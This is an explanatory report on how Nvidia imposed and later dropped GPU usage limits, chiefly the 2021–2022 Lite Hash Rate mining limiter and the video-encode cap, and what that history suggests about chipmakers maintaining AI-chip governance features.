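# How Nvidia loosened or dropped GPU usage restrictions once they stopped serving sales

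## What usage limits does Nvidia put on its GPUs, and who can change them?

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw computer games and that train and run much of modern AI. It has several times restricted what buyers may do with its GPUs, even though the silicon could do more, and has later loosened some of these restrictions. From 2021 it sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In October 2022 it removed the limiter through an ordinary software update. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes didn't mention the change. Nvidia also caps how many videos its gaming cards can encode at the same time. The cap was 2 in older Nvidia documentation, which a user copied into the developer-forum thread *Quadro vs GeForce for Parallel Encoding*,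 and is now 12 in NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note*. This history matters beyond consumer hardware because governments want AI chips to carry limits and checks that serve public purposes, such as proof of which country a chip is in, and Nvidia would have to build and maintain many of them. If Nvidia drops restrictions once they stop helping sales, it may not keep one for long that reduces sales from the start.

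### What GPUs do, and what mining was

A GPU runs thousands of simple calculations at once, applying the same arithmetic to many pieces of data, whereas an ordinary processor has a few general-purpose cores. Engineers first built GPUs for graphics. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), the same design turned out to suit deep learning and scientific computing. It also suited cryptocurrency mining.

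In proof-of-work mining, computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a currency's shared ledger, and the winner earns new coins. To win, a miner must find, by trial and error, an input x whose hash H(x), a scrambled number that nobody can predict without computing it, falls below a set target. If one guess succeeds with probability p, Monfared and colleagues explain, the expected work is proportional to 1/p, while anyone can check a winning answer with a single computation. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. The RTX 3080 Ti in TechPowerUp's report reached 112 million once the limiter was gone. At that rate, a puzzle with a one-in-a-trillion chance per guess takes about two and a half hours on average, and at half the rate it takes five. Under proof of stake, the network instead chooses who adds the next batch from among people who have locked up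 coins as a deposit, so a faster GPU earns nothing extra. Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, in the Merge, and eTeknix connected the switch to the limiter's disappearance a month later.

### One chip at several prices

Nvidia sells GPUs in three broad lines: GeForce cards for consumers, mainly gamers; professional cards for workstations used in design, film and engineering; and data-centre GPUs for servers. The top data-centre chips, such as the H100, are separate designs, but further down the range the lines share chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*, the GeForce RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 both use the GB202 chip. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server editions.

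TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* compared two cards that each have 170 of the die's 192 processor blocks switched on. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and in November 2026 a US reseller listed the RTX PRO 5500 at $17,999. The professional card has 84GB of error-correcting memory against the gaming card's 32GB, though its memory is 22% slower. It also has a different board and professional drivers, and its owner can split it into two isolated halves. Using the RTX 5090's launch price overstates the gap, because a memory shortage has since pushed prices up. TechSpot found rises of as much as 150% on consumer cards, with the RTX 5090 among the worst affected. Even if the RTX 5090 rose by the full 150%, to about $5,000, the professional card's list price would be about three and a half times as high. TechRadar judged that the extra memory did not come close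 to explaining the gap at launch prices.

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. Customers who would pay more can buy the cheap version, so a seller may make that version worse on purpose. Economists call the result a damaged good, a term from Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996). The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), a lecturer's short column on their article, describes a cheaper laser printer that IBM released in 1990. It was half as fast as IBM's more expensive model, and the only difference was a few added chips that slowed it down.

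An invented example shows why limiting a card can be profitable. Suppose a graphics card costs $200 to make and the potential buyers are 100 gamers and 10 video studios. A gamer would pay up to $500 for the full card and up to $480 for one that can encode only a couple of videos at once, since gamers seldom need more. A studio would pay up to $2,000 for the full card but only $600 for the limited one.

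- If the maker sells only the full card at $500, all 110 customers buy and the profit is 110 × $300 = $33,000.
- If it sells only the full card at $2,000, the studios alone buy and the profit is 10 × $1,800 = $18,000.
- If it sells the limited card at $480 and the full card at $1,880, gamers buy the first and studios the second. The profit is 100 × $280 + 10 × $1,680 = $44,800.

The full card is priced at $1,880 because studios could buy the limited card instead. That would leave a studio $120 better off than buying nothing, so the full card has to leave it at least as well off. By disabling a feature, the maker adds $11,800 to its profit without lowering its production costs.

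Limiting a feature raises profit only in some cases. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives a condition for when it does. Write v for what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) for what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c for the cost of making either. Selling both versions is more profitable than selling only the full one if the ratio (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, for v near the price the maker would charge for the full product alone. In the example, the ratio is 0.93 for a gamer and 0.22 for a studio. If the limit instead took a tenth of the card's value from everybody, gamers would pay $450 for the limited card and studios $1,800. The maker could then charge studios no more than $650 for the full card, and its profit would drop to $29,500, less than it earns with a single version. A useful limit therefore has to make the card much less valuable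 to the customers who would pay the most, and barely less valuable to the others. A cap on simultaneous encodes plausibly does this.

Buyers don't always lose, either. With 30 studios instead of 10, a maker selling only one version would earn the most by charging $2,000, and no gamer would get a card. Adding the limited version lets the maker sell to gamers too and lowers the studios' price to $1,880. Deneckere and McAfee meant cases like this when they observed that damaging goods may leave nobody worse off.

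Without the studios in this example, the limited card earns $28,000 from the gamers, while the full card would earn $30,000. The restriction now costs the maker $2,000, so a maker that cares only about profit would remove it. This simple commercial explanation fits much of what Nvidia has done, but that doesn't prove Nvidia's motive, and the real cases have complications that the example lacks.

### Where a limit can sit

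Whether a maker can lift a limit when circumstances change depends on how it imposed the limit. Sharp once sold a DVD player that differed from a more expensive model mainly in the plastic cover of its remote control, which hid the button for playing European discs. McAfee recounts that buyers cut a hole in the cover. Tesla sold a car with a 75 kWh battery that software held to 60 kWh. When owners in Florida had to flee a hurricane in 2017, they got the full capacity, apparently because Tesla had unlocked it remotely. Nvidia can limit a GPU in four places, which also differ in who can remove the limit.

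**Fuses.** A fuse is a one-time setting that the manufacturer burns into the chip. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody can change it afterwards. Chipmakers also use fuses to switch off parts of a die, either because those parts are defective or to differentiate products. The AD102 die, one generation before GB202, has three video encoders. Nvidia enabled all three on the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, and two on the GeForce RTX 4090. When Nvidia later relaxed its software cap on encoding, TechPowerUp pointed out that GeForce owners would gain no additional encoders.

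No one, including Nvidia, can lift a fused limit on a card already sold. Nvidia can choose a different setting for future cards, and it already sells GB202 with anywhere from 110 to 188 processor blocks enabled. Adding new circuitry takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to add a new hardware feature to all leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI.

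**Signed firmware** is low-level code that runs on the card and carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. The GPU checks the signature before running the code, so an owner cannot substitute their own. Gu and colleagues found that when an H100 starts up, the driver sends several firmware files to a security processor on the GPU, which verifies their signatures before launching the code. Nvidia can therefore change a firmware limit on cards already sold as fast as it can write, test and distribute a new version. It can often ship that version with a driver, but some firmware is stored in memory on the card, and the owner has to run a separate update to change it. The protection is good but not perfect. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check, causing a chip without defences against this to accept unsigned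 code.

**The driver** is the software on the host computer that operates the GPU, and Nvidia issues new versions often. The driver enforces the encoding cap, which applies to the total across all the GeForce cards in one computer, a total that a single chip cannot count. Nvidia can quickly lift a limit in the driver by releasing a new version. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that any card with the mining limiter regained its full speed on a computer running the new Windows driver 522.25 or Linux driver 520.56.06. Some owners had had their cards for more than a year, and Nvidia needed no recall or new hardware. Nvidia had done much the same by accident in 2021, with a driver update that TechPowerUp described as having defeated the limiter on the RTX 3060.

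Drivers run on the buyer's machine, so they are also the easiest technical layer for outsiders to bypass, and some mining programs could already get past the limiter before Nvidia withdrew it. Owners will gladly install a driver that removes a limit, but they have every reason to keep the old version if the new one adds a limit. Firmware can prevent this if the chip has rollback protection, which makes it reject any version numbered below a minimum stored in its secure memory. Without such protection, Nvidia can loosen a limit on cards already sold almost at will, but can tighten one only if their owners accept the update.

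A limit can also exist only in the text of a licence. A driver licence might, for example, forbid the use of consumer cards in data centres even though the cards would work there. Nvidia can change such a term by publishing a new licence, which applies to existing cards once their owners accept it, typically with the next driver. Enforcement depends on Nvidia learning of a breach and choosing to act, so a licence is a weak barrier to a hobbyist but a fairly strong one to a large company with lawyers. Some limits combine licence text with code. Nvidia sets out the encoding cap under the heading of licensing policy, in a document that it reserves the right to change at any time without notice, and the driver enforces the cap.

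### Limits that serve someone else

A governance feature is a function in a chip or its software that serves a public purpose by helping outsiders verify or limit how the chip is used. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives three examples. In location verification, servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. The delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server, which may show that the chip is not in China. A bandwidth limit allows fast communication only among a set number of chips, so that a buyer cannot join thousands of them to train a frontier model. Under offline licensing, a chip uses up a licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

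Location verification has a lot in common technically with the limits Nvidia already puts on its gaming cards, but it benefits different people. A commercial limit helps Nvidia by steering each customer towards the product Nvidia wants them to buy. Location verification mostly helps people outside the sale, such as a government that enforces export controls or a country that wants to know whether a rival is honouring a treaty. The buyer gets little from it and may dislike it, while Nvidia bears the engineering cost and risks losing the buyer.

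A governance feature does not necessarily reduce sales. CNAS notes that Apple's security chip, which lets only legitimate system software run on an iPhone, also deters theft, which customers value. The working paper also recommends that the US government exempt chips with suitable features from new export restrictions. Under such an exemption, a governance feature would open markets to Nvidia, so whether it costs revenue depends partly on export rules.

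Little of this exists in finished form. Monfared and colleagues find no built-in hardware-level oversight even on the H100, and they warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the usage counters on current GPUs. CNAS is more hopeful because chips from Nvidia and others already have many of the security functions that governance features would need, but it concedes that these functions would need considerable hardening against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. For chips already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware could make them stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This would be much quicker than waiting for new chips, but it would need substantial help from the chip's designer, because only the designer can sign the firmware.

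Petrie and Aarne's fuller design, which requires dedicated hardware, would prevent any single party from changing a chip's rules alone. The chip would accept a change only after enough members of a group named in advance had approved it. On Nvidia's current GPUs, a firmware change needs only Nvidia's approval.

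## Why did Nvidia limit cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and how did the limiter work?

### The first mining boom

Nvidia had already been through one Ethereum boom when it introduced the limiter. At the start of 2017 one ether, Ethereum's currency, cost less than $10, and a year later it cost nearly $800. Miners bought gaming cards in large numbers, especially in China. According to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, senior managers at Nvidia said internally that they wanted to capture the demand from miners, but also to shelter the gaming business from them and protect the supply of GPUs for gamers. Nvidia then launched a first line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which it marketed to large mining operations.

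Miners kept buying gaming cards anyway. Gaming brought in more than half of Nvidia's $9.7 billion revenue in fiscal 2018, which ended in January 2018. Gaming revenue grew 52% year on year in the second quarter and 25% in the third. Nvidia couldn't track which cards went to miners, but its staff estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. In its quarterly reports, Nvidia told investors that miners were buying CMPs but left out the effect of mining on gaming sales. The SEC found that this gave the false impression that mining had not meaningfully affected gaming growth. Nvidia settled in May 2022, paying a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

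Investors had kept asking about mining because the income from it could disappear as fast as it had come. When the boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, who then had less reason to buy new ones. In *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech, Smith and Cutress (2021) recalled that the aftermath significantly hurt both Nvidia and its rival AMD.

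### The announcement of February 2021

By early 2021 cryptocurrency prices had reached record highs and Nvidia had just launched its RTX 30 series. An RTX 3090 could earn a miner about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, so few cards reached the shops and those that did were expensive.

On 18 February, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale at $329, Nvidia announced two measures on its blog. Wuebbling wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new card's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about 50%. Nvidia also launched the CMP line for professional miners. These cards had no display outputs, which improved airflow and let miners pack them more densely, and they ran at a lower peak voltage and frequency. Wuebbling added that the CMPs did not meet GeForce specifications, so making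 them would not reduce the supply for gamers. Smith and Cutress guessed that some of the chips might have defects in their display circuitry.

The CMPs were not especially good at mining. Smith and Cutress set Nvidia's figures for them beside the rates that unrestricted GeForce cards achieved:

| Card | Ethereum hash rate (million guesses per second, MH/s) | Power (watts) | MH/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
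| GeForce RTX 3090 | 121 | 290 | 0.42 |
| GeForce RTX 3080 | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
| GeForce RTX 3070 | 62 | 117 | 0.53 |
| GeForce RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| CMP 50HX | 45 | 250 | 0.18 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 | 185 | 0.19 |
| CMP 30HX | 26 | 125 | 0.21 |

The fastest CMP was slower than an RTX 3080 and drew more power. Smith and Cutress thought it would make financial sense only at around $600. The power columns aren't strictly comparable. The CMP figures are Nvidia's official ratings, while the GeForce figures come from Minerstat, a service for miners, who often tune their cards to save electricity. But the GeForce cards are ahead on hash rate alone.

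In *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*, Shilov reported that the Chinese site Expreview tested an RTX 3060 with the limiter and found that it mined at 20 to 22 MH/s. This was about half its unrestricted speed and slower than any of the four CMP cards. Without the limiter, the $329 gaming card would have come close to the 50HX, the second-fastest CMP.

### How the driver recognised mining

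Wuebbling wrote only that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. The algorithm reads memory in a conspicuous pattern. For every guess, the card reads 128 bytes from each of 64 unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. Each guess therefore needs about 8 kilobytes, so the speed of a card's memory largely determines its hash rate. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 gigabytes per second, enough for about 44 million guesses, which is twice the top limited rate in Expreview's test. Few games would read memory this way for hours. Nvidia did not say whether its driver looked at memory traffic, the calculations themselves or something else. Smith and Cutress didn't know how the driver slowed the card. It might have lowered the clock frequency or restricted the work to half of the hardware.

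Readers of their article argued about whether detection could work at all. One of them, Billy Tallis, contrasted the limiter with Intel's block on overclocking, which means running a processor faster than its rated speed. He pointed out that a processor can easily measure its own speed, but identifying a program's purpose is a different kind of problem. He compared Nvidia's task to writing antivirus software and expected the detector to flag some programs that weren't mining. Another reader replied that a cryptocurrency is a much easier target than a virus, because a virus writer can change the code at any time, while changing Ethereum's algorithm would split the currency in two and disrupt everyone who used it.

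The driver recognised only Ethereum's mining algorithm, which was well known and which thousands of people ran publicly and could not easily alter. A miner could therefore still use an RTX 3060 at full speed for a currency whose algorithm the driver didn't target.

The driver also checked how the owner had installed the card. A gaming PC normally has one graphics card in a wide slot, with a monitor plugged into it. Miners often connect many cards to one computer, each through a single data lane (PCIe x1), because mining needs little communication with the rest of the machine. They rarely attach a monitor to each card. According to *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021), Nvidia's checks included looking for single-lane connections and missing monitors. An owner could get around these checks with a different motherboard and a few cheap monitors or dummy plugs, but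 for somebody running thousands of cards that would add cost and take up space.

### Why owners couldn't simply edit the driver

Smith and Cutress initially doubted that a limit in the driver would last, because miners would need to crack only one version and could then use it with every RTX 3060. Nvidia told journalists that it had prevented this. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported that the company first claimed nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then said more narrowly that end users could not remove it from the driver. Nvidia attributed this to a "secure handshake" between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon and the BIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

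Nvidia published no description of the handshake. Smith (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the handshake relied on signature checks for the BIOS and the driver, so a card would reject an edited driver. Nvidia's Linux drivers also contained the limiter, which mattered because most professional miners were thought to use Linux.

Signature checks verify who issued a driver but not whether it contains the limiter, so they could not block a driver without the limiter if Nvidia itself had signed it. Nvidia signed such a driver within a month of the card's launch.

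### Driver 470.05 and Nvidia's response

In the second week of March 2021, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme, who test early versions of Windows. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that an RTX 3060 with this driver could mine Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the driver inadvertently included internal development code that removed the limiter "in some configurations", and it withdrew the driver.

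By then people had copies of the driver. It carried a genuine Nvidia signature, so the cards accepted it, and it had no expiry date. Smith concluded that miners on Windows could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because there was no equivalent leak for Linux and the check on the card's connection still worked. Owners with one or two cards in ordinary slots benefited more than industrial mines did.

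Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned a profit of around $5 a day, so a card bought at its $329 list price would pay for itself in about 66 days. Halving the hash rate would extend this to about 140 days, assuming that electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the limited card used as much of it as the unrestricted one. The limited card was therefore a much worse investment but still a reasonable one, as long as the price of ether held up and the miner could find a card at list price.

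Nvidia responded on 29 April with driver 466.27, which was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number because Nvidia develops several numbered branches of its driver in parallel. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would work only with 466.27 or later, so they could not run the faulty 470.05.

Nvidia didn't explain how it would stop a new card from working with an old driver. In what he called an educated guess, Smith wrote that Nvidia had probably blown one or two fuses in the new chips so that they could not run older versions of the BIOS. The newer BIOS would then require a newer driver, which would apply the limiter. He compared this to the security of games consoles, an area where Nvidia had some experience because it supplied the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Shilov wrote that the revised limiter relied on a combination of GPU ID, firmware and driver. A new ID might have been enough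 to exclude the old driver without any fuse, since a driver normally loads only for hardware on its list. The two explanations are compatible, but Nvidia has not confirmed either.

In Expreview's test, the limiter took effect immediately on a revised card but needed some time to start on the original RTX 3060. The revised card performed just as well in games. Nvidia told Smith that it would not label the new cards differently, so buyers could not tell from the box which version they were getting.

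None of this affected cards people already owned, because anyone with an RTX 3060 from before mid-May could keep driver 470.05 and go on mining at full speed. Smith and Cutress noted that Nvidia had the same problem with the rest of the RTX 30 series, which it had sold since 2020 with unrestricted drivers. Nvidia had to build the limit into newly made cards to extend it.

### From one card to almost the whole series

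In May 2021, Nvidia announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* (Wuebbling) that newly manufactured RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards would also mine Ethereum at a reduced rate, starting with shipments late that month. This time the boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, because these models had originally gone on sale with a full hash rate.

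The new RTX 3080 Ti and RTX 3070 Ti had the limiter from the start. Shilov passed on an early test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 58 MH/s, about half the rate of an RTX 3090 and roughly that of a far cheaper RTX 3070. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) counted three versions of the limiter in all:

- The first came with the RTX 3060 in February 2021.
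- The second covered the cards made from mid-2021, including revised RTX 3060s.
- The third arrived in 2022 with the RTX 3050 and a 12GB version of the RTX 3080.

The boxes were labeled only "LHR", whichever version of the limiter the card had. Nvidia kept revising the limiter while mining software developers were finding ways around it, so the later versions were at least partly fixes for those workarounds.

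Nvidia never applied the limiter to the RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the series when the limiter appeared, and gave no reason in either announcement. The limiter may have been unnecessary there, since the card mined only 23% faster than an RTX 3080 at more than twice the list price. Leaving it out also meant miners could still buy one GeForce card that ran at full speed.

### What the mining cards earned

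Nvidia at first expected $50 million of CMP revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2022, which ended on 2 May 2021. It raised the forecast to $150 million in April, according to a company announcement carried by I-Connect007, *NVIDIA Announces Q1 Fiscal 2022 Revenue Tracking Above Outlook*. Actual revenue was $155 million. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021), finance chief Colette Kress forecast $400 million for the next quarter and said the new cards had helped raise the company's profit margin.

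Sales then fell well short. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the second-quarter results, put CMP revenue at $266 million. Nvidia attributed the shortfall to reduced mining profitability in the call transcribed in NVIDIA's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Kress expected a "minimal contribution" from then on, as Thubron, in *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*, reported. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* completes the series:

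| Quarter of fiscal 2022 | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First (to 2 May 2021) | $155 million | $2.76 billion |
| Second (to 1 August 2021) | $266 million | $3.06 billion |
| Third (to 31 October 2021) | $105 million | $3.22 billion |
| Fourth (to 30 January 2022) | $24 million | $3.42 billion |
| Full year | $550 million | $12.46 billion |

CMPs brought in about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year. Meanwhile, over 80% of the GeForce GPUs Nvidia shipped in the second quarter from its Ampere generation, which includes the RTX 30 series, had the limiter. By the fourth quarter, nearly all the desktop ones did.

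### Cards for gamers, or a separate market for miners?

Each time, Nvidia said publicly that it wanted GeForce cards to reach gamers. The SEC's findings offer some evidence that it meant this, since they show managers talking internally in 2017 about protecting the supply for gamers. But the same managers also wanted revenue from miners, and their 2017 discussions are only indirect evidence of what Nvidia wanted in 2021.

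It is hard to establish whether more cards reached gamers. The 80% figure counts cards built with the limiter and doesn't show who bought them, though Thubron took it as a sign that most cards had gone to gamers rather than miners. Miners could still make money at half speed, and by August 2021 a workaround had reportedly restored 70% of the full rate. Nvidia said at the end of the fiscal year that it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand. Smith and Cutress had predicted that the RTX 3060 would be no easier to find than the other cards, because miners would outbid gamers as long as ether stayed above roughly $1,000.

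They put more weight on the CMPs and on Nvidia's commercial interests. They observed that Nvidia had built its business on strictly separated markets, and that a card only for miners would let it charge miners as much as they would pay without affecting gaming prices. Gamers would also have no use for the card second-hand, so it could not flood the used market when the boom ended. Nvidia's executives talked openly about some of these advantages. In NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), from 24 February, Kress said that CMPs would give the company some idea of how much of its revenue came from mining, and promised to report the figure every quarter. The SEC later penalised Nvidia for leaving this kind of information out of its 2017 reports.

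On the May call, an analyst, Vivek Arya, asked whether CMPs would contain the effects of cryptocurrency, so that a slump would do less damage than the one in 2018 and 2019. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that a GeForce card could mine but a CMP could not play games, and he hoped the CMPs would stay in the mines. Nvidia makes one sale if a miner buys a GeForce card and later sells it to a gamer, but two if the miner buys a CMP and the gamer buys a new GeForce card. During a shortage, Nvidia gains that extra sale only if CMPs don't use chips that could have gone into GeForce cards, and Nvidia said that they didn't.

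The limiter resembles a damaged good, but the CMP was hardly a better version that miners would pay more for. It was slower than the best gaming cards and had little resale value, which Smith and Cutress considered a significant factor for miners. CMP sales were $550 million, against $12.5 billion for gaming, so extracting more money from miners can hardly have been the main benefit. It seems more likely that Nvidia's commercial motive was to protect its gaming business from another glut of used cards and from the anger of customers who couldn't buy a new one. This also fits what Nvidia said in public, since both the company and gamers benefit when gamers can buy new cards at normal prices.

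Nvidia could mostly help gamers without losing sales in 2021, so the two motives rarely conflicted. Cards were scarce enough that if the limiter put off a miner, somebody else would buy the card. Kress said in February that the entire RTX 30 series had been hard to keep in stock and that distributors and shops held even fewer cards than three months before. In April Nvidia expected demand to exceed supply for much of the year, and in August Huang guessed that supply would remain tight for most of 2022.

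Even without that queue, Nvidia would have lost a moderate amount if every miner had stopped buying. Kress cited analysts' estimates that mining had contributed $100 million to $300 million in the quarter before the limiter, or 4% to 12% of gaming revenue. Gaming revenue rose in each of the next four quarters, while Nvidia extended the limiter from none of its cards to nearly all its new desktop ones. Supply was growing too, so the rise doesn't prove that the limiter cost Nvidia nothing. Nvidia may have passed up some of the higher prices that miners would have paid, but it sold its GPUs to card manufacturers, so at least part of that extra money would have gone to them, to distributors and to resellers.

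All of this depended on the shortage and the mining boom. On 28 February 2021, three days after the RTX 3060 went on sale, a reader of Smith and Cutress's article called the limiter a temporary fix and said Nvidia could rescind it once the bubble burst.

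## Why did Nvidia remove the mining limiter in 2022?

That reader's forecast came true in October 2022, when Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. By then miners had found ways around it and Nvidia had more graphics cards than it could easily sell, so the bursting of the bubble is only one possible reason. Nvidia didn't explain the removal, but some explanations fit the order of events much better than others.

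### Fourteen months of workarounds

The first big breach of the limiter came from NBMiner, a program for mining Ethereum. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported on 15 August that an update had raised RTX 30 cards with the limiter from 50% of their full speed to between 68% and 70%. Another program, T-Rex, added a different workaround in October, but nobody could mine only Ethereum at full speed until May 2022.

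Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference in December 2021 that nobody would be able to unlock the cards completely. According to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021), she expected large miners to buy specialised hardware instead. She also thought gamers would benefit from Ethereum's coming switch to proof of stake. Nine months before the Merge, Nvidia's management therefore knew that the demand behind the limiter would end, though not exactly when.

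In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, at least a terabyte by the group's account, and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported that Nvidia refused. The group then leaked more than 71,000 employees' login details and gave Nvidia until 4 March to make all its GPU drivers open source. Nvidia's refusal is weak evidence of how much it valued the limiter. Giving in to extortion invites more demands, so Nvidia had good reason to refuse even if it no longer cared about the limiter.

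In early May NiceHash, which makes mining software, recovered the rest of the speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported 117 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85–88 MH/s using earlier workarounds, although a few RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. According to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, the software unlocked every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12GB RTX 3080, which had the newest version of the limiter. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware reported that NiceHash had reached 90% of full speed on those two.

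About two weeks after the full unlock, Nvidia released driver 512.95, which brought the limiter back. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, described a video in which an RTX 3060 mined at only 25 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 46 MH/s when fully unlocked. The change was probably deliberate, given the timing, though an update can break a workaround by accident and Murtaza quoted no statement from Nvidia about its intentions. Owners who stayed on an older driver could still mine at full speed.

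Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. By 13 October, Nvidia card owners had discovered that driver 522.25 no longer contained the limiter.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this in its own test. Ethereum could no longer be mined, so the magazine mined Ethereum Classic, which uses a nearly identical algorithm that the limiter also slowed down. An RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 MH/s with driver 516.41 to over 103 MH/s with driver 522.25, a gain of about 37%. If the limiter had still been halving the card's speed, the first figure would have been closer to 52 MH/s, so PC Gamer's mining program may have had a partial workaround built in.

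Tests by two owners gave similar results. The owner whose RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s used a program without any workaround, so the card's speed had doubled. Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature* reported that the YouTube channel Rabid Mining got 47 MH/s from an RTX 3060, which matches the unlocked speed Murtaza gave.

### A deliberate but silent removal

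Nvidia mistakenly released a driver without the limiter in March 2021, then withdrew it. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Removes Driver for Bypassing Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 3060* reported that Nvidia also posted a notice on its developer site. In October 2022, the limiter disappeared from the Windows and Linux drivers at the same time, so Nvidia probably removed it deliberately.

Nvidia introduced the limiter publicly but removed it without an announcement. KitGuru found nothing official from Nvidia and thought the company should at least have listed the change in its patch notes. Nvidia's financial report of 16 November discusses the Merge but doesn't mention the limiter.

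This silence is weak evidence of Nvidia's motives. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 522.25 Driver Analysis* found that the same driver also made games run faster on two older generations of cards, and Nvidia left that good news out of its change list too. TechPowerUp complained that Nvidia's release notes almost always missed something. Nvidia may not have wanted to remind gamers of the limiter, or it may not have thought the change worth mentioning.

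The next generation, the RTX 40 series, seems never to have had a limiter. Its first model, the RTX 4090, went on sale that same month, and driver 522.25 added support for it. PC Gamer had seen no mention of a limiter on that card. Nvidia later designed the RTX 5090D for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Before its launch, a forum user claimed that the card locked itself after three seconds of certain kinds of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. If the claim was right, that limit had more to do with export law than with gamers.

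### Why October and not May?

The limiter was already broken when Nvidia dropped it, but that doesn't seem to explain the decision. Nvidia could have dropped the limiter in May, but repaired it in driver 512.95 instead. Nvidia had also built a third version into the cards it launched in early 2022, months after NBMiner had partly defeated the second.

The limiter still had some effect after it was broken. Digital Trends pointed out that not all mining software could get past it, so owners had to choose the right program, and after driver 512.95 they also had to be careful about which version they installed. This was a small nuisance for a professional miner. The workarounds made the limiter less useful to Nvidia and so easier to give up, but they don't explain why Nvidia waited another five months.

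Nvidia can't have been keeping the limiter to sell its dedicated mining cards either. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* described revenue from these cards as "nominal" in both quarters from February to July 2022. If the limiter had been meant only to steer miners towards them, it would have been pointless before Nvidia repaired it in May. The repair makes more sense if Nvidia was still trying to keep GeForce cards available to gamers, or to limit the number of used cards that miners would later resell.

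The Merge fits the October date much better. PC Gamer concluded that the limiter no longer had a purpose, because Ethereum mining had ended and reportedly no other currency paid well enough to replace it. Ethereum's miners could not simply move to a smaller currency. Proof-of-work currencies typically pay out about the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, so each newcomer would reduce the other miners' income.

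PC Gamer estimated that a card drawing 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic at the energy prices of the time. Its RTX 3080 Ti reached about 100 MH/s with the new driver and 75 MH/s with the old one. Mining would have lost money with either driver, so the limiter no longer deterred miners.

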